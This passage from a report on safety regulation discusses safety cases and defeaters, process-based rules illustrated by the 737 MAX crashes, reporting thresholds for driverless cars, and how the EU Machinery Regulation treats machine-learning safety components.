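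Supporters of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for flaws into the document. In one approach, authors attach possible counter-arguments, called defeaters, to each claim. For the claim that a car stops for pedestrians, a defeater might be "the path predictor loses the pedestrian's history when her label changes". The authors must then disprove it with evidence, change the design or admit that the doubt remains. An independent reviewer can add defeaters that the authors missed.

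This works well against biased reasoning about known hazards, but less well against hazards that nobody thinks of. Cruise's staff, who at first dismissed the San Francisco scenario, might never have written a defeater for it. There is also little experimental evidence on how often reviewers find serious errors in safety cases. A regulator could measure this by planting flaws in a sample of cases and counting how many the reviewers catch.

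Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them more on the main risks, and rename them "risk cases". Without a safety case, the reasons for thinking a system is safe would be scattered among engineers and documents, where an outsider could hardly challenge them.

### Rules about process

The Alliance argues that regulating a company's process "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved. The same objection applies to learning assurance, because a developer can document its data carefully, follow every step and still produce a network that fails too often.

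Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. The function was ordinary software and broadly met its requirements, but these let it act on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Checking code against requirements cannot reveal that the requirements are dangerous. For a learned component, a gap in the training data can have the same effect as a bad requirement.

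The best defence of process rules is that regulators often have no alternative. Nobody can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service, but an inspector can check whether the developer tested the network on images also used for training. Careful development has also worked well for conventional flight software, which has seldom caused a fatal crash by failing to meet its requirements. That record is much weaker evidence that process rules will work for neural networks, because nobody can trace a network's parameters to a requirement.

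Process rules are therefore more convincing when a regulator combines them with measurements of results. The UN rules do this through in-service reporting, but this provides measurements only after the cars are on the road, and the results depend on which events must be reported. The January draft set thresholds such as a person needing medical attention or a vehicle needing towing. The Alliance considers these too broad, since a driverless car may need towing after minor damage to a sensor. But a threshold that requires injury or damage would miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus without touching anyone.

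### Learned safety functions in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, takes a component-based approach to factory robots and other machines. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but they must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government, for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a machine has such a system built in, they must also involve a notified body, but only to assess that system.

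A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes too close might need assessment by a notified body. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, check an individual machine, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system. The manufacturer cannot avoid this assessment by following a published standard.

The term "self-evolving behaviour" is open to interpretation. It clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory. A network that the manufacturer trained and then froze could fall outside the requirement on a narrow reading, because it does not evolve after sale. It may still fail to detect a worker for the same reasons as any other learned detector.
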